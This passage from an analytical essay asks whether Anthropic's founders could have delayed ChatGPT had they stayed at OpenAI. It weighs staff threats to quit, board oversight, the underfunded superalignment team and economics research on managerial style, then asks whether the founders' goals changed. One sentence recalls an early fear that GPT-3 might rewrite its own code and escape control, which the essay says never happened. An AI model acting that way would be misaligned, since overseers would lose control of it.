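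The executives discussed the plan with at least one potential donor but dropped it later that month, after several employees had talked about quitting. Hedley thought Altman always gave more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the possibility of a war between great powers.

Brockman says he wasn't serious. OpenAI described the discussions as being about how to encourage cooperation between nations, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against each other*. If the plan was only a brainstorm, the staff didn't stop much. But documents from the time and several witnesses support the more serious version, and Clark, who now works for a competitor, is only one of those witnesses.

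The threat worked in unusually favorable conditions. OpenAI was a small nonprofit that had persuaded programmers to take large pay cuts for the sake of its mission, so it could hardly replace them by offering more money. The plan was shocking enough that a junior researcher thought it was insane on first hearing it. It was also still only an idea, with no contract signed or product built, so the executives lost little by dropping it.

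None of this applied to ChatGPT. OpenAI's leaders regarded it as a modest demonstration, and its staff would probably not have threatened to resign over a free chatbot built on technology the company was already selling. To stop it, the founders would have had to recognize its importance, which almost nobody did in November 2022.

### What they could have delayed

Argument was the easiest method and probably the weakest. Amodei had won one big argument at OpenAI, over training GPT-3 on the whole Microsoft cluster, but Altman, Brockman and Sutskever agreed with him on that. When the safety group opposed the sale of GPT-3, it lost. Amodei later said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in 2024, that it is "incredibly unproductive" to try to argue with someone else's vision. He thought it better to leave with people you trust and build something that others will want to copy. He said this changes a company's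 behavior far more than arguing with your boss does.

Amodei had good reason by then to think so, because he had left and done very well. But if he already held this view in 2020, he would have been unlikely to spend two more years contesting every launch. Staying on as a permanent opposition would have taken more patience for internal argument than he had.

The founders might still have gained some testing time by arguing persistently. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the GPT-4o model before its launch in 2024. If senior people had insisted on a month, the model would have come out three weeks later. Insisting on more time at each launch would have made the company more careful, but it would hardly have changed the year any product was released.

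Control of research could have given the founders more power to delay the chatbot. OpenAI had set it aside in the fall of 2022, and a research head who disliked the project could have kept the people who knew it best busy with other work, perhaps for a few months. Altman would eventually have noticed and ordered them back to it, and as chief executive he also controlled the computing power that researchers needed.

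In 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work on keeping very capable AI under human control. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that it got 1 or 2 percent. When Leike complained, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and was one of the two people who could supposedly ask Altman to resign, so Amodei probably would not have fared much better.

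The founders' influence over research could also have sped OpenAI up. They had just built the best language model in the world and wanted to build a bigger one. When they left, OpenAI lost the GPT-3 paper's first two authors, which probably slowed it down. If they had all stayed, it might have trained GPT-4 before 2022. A better model would have made a better chatbot, and somebody would have wanted to release it.

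A group can threaten to leave only a few times, and the founders did leave. Within a year of their departure, OpenAI dropped the API's waiting list, and it then released ChatGPT. Later departures had no greater visible effect. Fortune (2024) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, as saying that half of OpenAI's safety staff had left within several months. A month after that report, the company was disbanding another team, which had studied how ready the world was for AGI.

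A threat to quit can also help the other side, because it favors whoever has the support of most of the staff. In November 2023, six years after a few employees had used the threat to stop the countries plan, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees, including Sutskever and Murati, signed a letter threatening to quit unless he returned, and the board gave in, as *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts. If Anthropic's founders and their allies had still been at OpenAI, fewer people might have signed, but the dismissal came a year after ChatGPT's release, so this couldn't have delayed it.

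The board had the most formal power and could have forbidden any launch. The founders were connected to it through Holden Karnofsky, a director who is Dario Amodei's brother-in-law. Karnofsky objected to the investor-owned company because he thought it undervalued the nonprofit, but his objection didn't stop it. According to notes from the time, he voted against the company. A lawyer then warned that a dissenting vote might lead someone to investigate the new structure, and the minutes recorded an abstention. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

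Directors also can't stop what they don't know about. According to a New Yorker passage that thezvi reprints, Altman briefed the board for hours without telling it that Microsoft had let people in India use an early ChatGPT before finishing a mandatory safety review. Tasha McCauley, a director, heard about it when an employee took her aside as she left the meeting.

This makes one of Amodei's terms for staying, that he report directly to the board, more important than it looks. He could then have told the directors about a launch in advance and asked them to postpone it. If he had recognized ChatGPT's importance and a majority had agreed with him, he might have delayed it by half a year. Without that reporting line, he probably could not have delayed it by more than two or three months.

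How much the founders could have changed depends on the terms they stayed on. They could have accepted Altman's terms, with little more power than before, or won Amodei's, under which Brockman would no longer have worked with Amodei and the head of research could have bypassed the chief executive. The hypothesis that OpenAI would have moved more slowly is much more plausible in the second case, but that case is also less likely, because Altman didn't accept those terms when he had the chance.

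### Executives who change companies

Economists have studied whether executives bring their way of running a business with them when they change employers. If they do, the founders' conduct at Anthropic should be some guide to what they would have done with similar power at OpenAI.

The best-known study is Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*. They couldn't simply compare companies run by different people, because a company that spends heavily under one executive may always have spent heavily. They therefore followed executives who had worked for at least two companies, and estimated an equation that amounts to this:

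company's policy in a given year = company effect + year effect + effect of measured conditions + manager effect + unexplained remainder

The company effect captures what stays the same at that company over time, and the year effect captures what happened to every company that year. Measured conditions include size and cash flow. The manager effect, which economists call a manager fixed effect, is whatever is still associated with the same person in both jobs after these are accounted for.

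For example, suppose a company normally buys one other company a year but buys two a year while a certain executive works there. She then moves to a company that normally buys three a year, and it starts buying four. If business conditions don't explain the increases, her fixed effect is one extra acquisition a year. If she had spent her whole career at the first company, nobody could have separated her effect from the company's.

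Bertrand and Schoar studied about 600 large American companies from 1969 to 1999, and slightly over 500 executives who had spent at least three years at each of their companies. They first measured how much of the variation in a company policy they could explain without knowing who the managers were, then added the manager effects. This explained more than four additional percentage points of the variation on average, with about 11 for the number of acquisitions and only two for debt.

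Individual executives differed widely. The average company made about 0.7 acquisitions a year. An executive at the 25th percentile was associated with 0.49 fewer than expected, and one at the 75th percentile with 0.44 more. Executives also behaved similarly from one company to the next. If an executive's first company had 1 percent more debt than expected, the second tended to have about half a percent more than expected.

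As a check, Bertrand and Schoar repeated the analysis as if each executive had joined the second company three years earlier. The resemblance almost vanished, which suggests that policies changed only after the executive arrived. But they didn't claim to have measured executives' causal effect on policies, because boards don't hire at random. A board that wants the company to make acquisitions may look for an executive who has made them before.

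*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) tried to avoid this problem by studying chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to company policy. If managers have strong personal styles, a company that loses its chief executive to a heart attack should change course unusually often, since the successor will have different tastes. An earlier version, which Small (2011) posted as *Managers Who Lack Style*, covered 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007 and counted deaths, health problems and some ordinary retirements as such departures. It found no significant unusual change in growth, investment, debt or profitability.

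The 2013 paper reached a similar result for these departures. Policy changes were unusually large after other departures, such as those in which the board wanted someone new, and they were larger when the board probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and his colleagues concluded that an executive's style can matter, but mainly as something a board anticipates and selects. They also found that executives didn't carry their styles from one employer to the next, which contradicts Bertrand and Schoar.

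They also had a statistical objection, which Carow (2024) explains in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model for firm-level dependent variables*. When they randomly assigned executives to companies where those executives had never worked, the "manager effects" were still significant. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, repeated Bertrand and Schoar's study, found weaker effects, and got results about as strong when they shuffled the managers. An executive can't have influenced a company he never joined, so at least some of the original effects must be noise.

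The dispute continues. Carow's simulations show that shuffling can miss real effects when few managers change jobs. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, followed 1,683 executives and found that a model with manager effects explained 50 percent of the variation in how strongly a company's shares move with the market, compared with 43 percent without them. They also cite a study by Bennedsen and colleagues in which companies' investment and profits changed when the chief executive was in the hospital. Those changes are hard to explain by selection, because boards don't choose when a chief executive falls ill.

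Executives probably have some style of their own, but they take less of it from one company to the next than Bertrand and Schoar's figures suggest. Even by those figures, the founders' habits at Anthropic would be only a partial guide to how they would have run OpenAI, since about half of the extra debt carried over between companies.

Anthropic is also a particularly bad case for the method. Only its founders have ever run the company, so an economist couldn't separate their effect from Anthropic's, or one founder's effect from another's. In a small worked example by Carow, people who work at the same company in the same years all get the same estimated effect, whatever each of them did.

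If Fee and his colleagues are right, inferring OpenAI's path from Anthropic's sales could lead to the right conclusion for the wrong reason. Companies would follow much the same course whoever was in charge, which favors the same-path hypothesis. But Anthropic's sales would then mostly reflect its market and its need for money, so they would be no evidence of what its founders wanted.

Individual managers may well have mattered more at OpenAI than at the companies in these studies. Schoar and her colleagues found stronger effects in smaller firms, and OpenAI in 2020 was much smaller than the corporations in the Forbes lists. Dessein and Santos, in *Managerial Style and Attention*, argue on theoretical grounds that managers matter most in complex environments, because they give their limited attention to what they already know best, which magnifies small differences between them. A laboratory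 deciding how to sell the first large language model is a good example of such an environment. Managers below the chief executive can matter too. In Bertrand and Schoar's data, division heads and chief operating officers accounted for much of the effect on acquisitions.

OpenAI's history allows a crude version of their timing test. If the founders had been holding back commercialization as vice presidents, commercialization should have sped up soon after they left. OpenAI launched the API and licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft while they were there. After Amodei's departure, it took about eleven months to drop the API's waiting list and almost two years to release ChatGPT. This suggests that the founders weren't slowing OpenAI much in the jobs they had. But it is only one company, and the departures also took away people who could have built new products, which would have hidden some of the acceleration.

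### Whether they still want what they wanted in 2020

People can change a lot in six years, and the founders have had more reason to change than most people. They have seen much more capable AI, hired thousands of people, taken money from outside investors and become extremely rich.

New evidence about AI may have changed the founders' beliefs more than their goals. In 2024 Amodei pointed out that the best models had gone from solving 3 or 4 percent of a set of real programming tasks to about 50 percent in ten months. He thought that if such trends continued, very powerful AI would arrive by 2026 or 2027. Someone who expects that may decide that this is the worst time to fall behind, though the same person might have been content to wait in 2020, when dangerous models seemed further off.

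Experience may also have made the founders less afraid of some things and more afraid of others. OpenAI's safety group had feared that GPT-3 could rewrite its own code and escape, but customers used it for years without that happening. Claude Mythos, however, could find serious flaws in every major operating system. A founder whose values never changed could have become more relaxed about selling chatbots and stricter about selling models that are good at hacking.

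As Anthropic's staff has grown, its conduct has become a less direct guide to its founders. In the same 2024 interview, Amodei said he would rather have 100 talented people who shared a mission than 1,000 people of whom only 200 were talented and shared it. Anthropic had just slowed its hiring at around 900 to 950 people, because he thought a company had to be much more careful about growth once it reached about a thousand. Two years later it had 5,300. Either he changed his mind, or the business needed people faster than he liked. Many of those people came to build or sell products, and their jobs depend on that work continuing.

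Outside investors have added pressure in the same direction. The founders still have about half of the votes on general matters, so they can resist shareholders more easily than most executives can. But they need investors to keep buying shares, and people who depend on someone's approval often come to share some of that person's views, even if they are never outvoted.

The founders' wealth is the most obvious reason for suspicion. After the listing, each had a stake worth more than $20 billion. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. If they do, each would keep at least $4 billion at the listing price and still have a large financial interest in Anthropic's success.

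The pledge weakens the suspicion that the founders sell Claude to get rich, but it doesn't make them indifferent to sales. If a founder's shares gain $1 billion, $800 million would now go to causes the founder believes in. A generous person may want a high share price more for that reason than for a private fortune. The founders had no such stakes when they held back Claude in 2022, so the suspicion applies less to their decisions that year than to those they have made since.

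Some of the founders' wishes seem to have lasted. Amodei objected to certain government buyers in 2017 and to certain government uses in 2026, and he has wanted the largest possible models throughout. Schoar and her colleagues found that executives who started their careers in a recession later ran companies in a way that made the companies' shares less sensitive to the market, so early experience can have lasting effects. But Bertrand and Schoar expressly allowed that managers might learn or develop their style over time. The wish to let rivals release the best models first has lasted least well. The founders seem to have held it from about 2019 to 2022 and acted on it little, if at all, after 2023.

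If the founders changed their minds between 2020 and 2026, both their sales and their restraint in 2026 are weaker evidence of how eager to sell or how cautious they were in 2020. They might have become more commercial because of money and competition, or more cautious because the models became more dangerous.

The earlier illustrative ratios can show the effect. They were 5 for holding back a finished model (0.5 against 0.1) and the critic's 3 for fast growth (0.9 against 0.3). Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the founders' later wishes had nothing to do with what they wanted in 2020. If the two were unrelated, each kind of evidence is equally likely whatever they wanted in 2020, and its probability is the average of its two figures.

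| Illustrative evidence | Ratio if wishes never changed | Ratio with a 30% chance of change | Probability from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back a model | 5 for wanting to wait | 2.75 for wanting to wait | 83% falls to 73% |
| Fast growth | 3 for eagerness to sell | 2.1 for eagerness to sell | 75% falls to 67.5% |

For the first row, the new probabilities are 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.44 and 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.16, so their ratio is 2.75. Both pieces of evidence become weaker. The chance of a change should also be higher for evidence from 2026 than for evidence from 2022, so the recent growth loses more strength as evidence than the decision to hold back the first Claude.

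The founders might also have changed their minds if they had stayed at OpenAI, where they would have seen the same progress in AI and the same rush of customers after ChatGPT. What they want now may therefore be a better guide than what they wanted in 2020 to how they would have handled OpenAI's decisions in 2026, such as whether to run ads or sign the Pentagon's contract. It is a much poorer guide to what they would have done in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, because none of them had yet seen how much a popular chatbot could earn.
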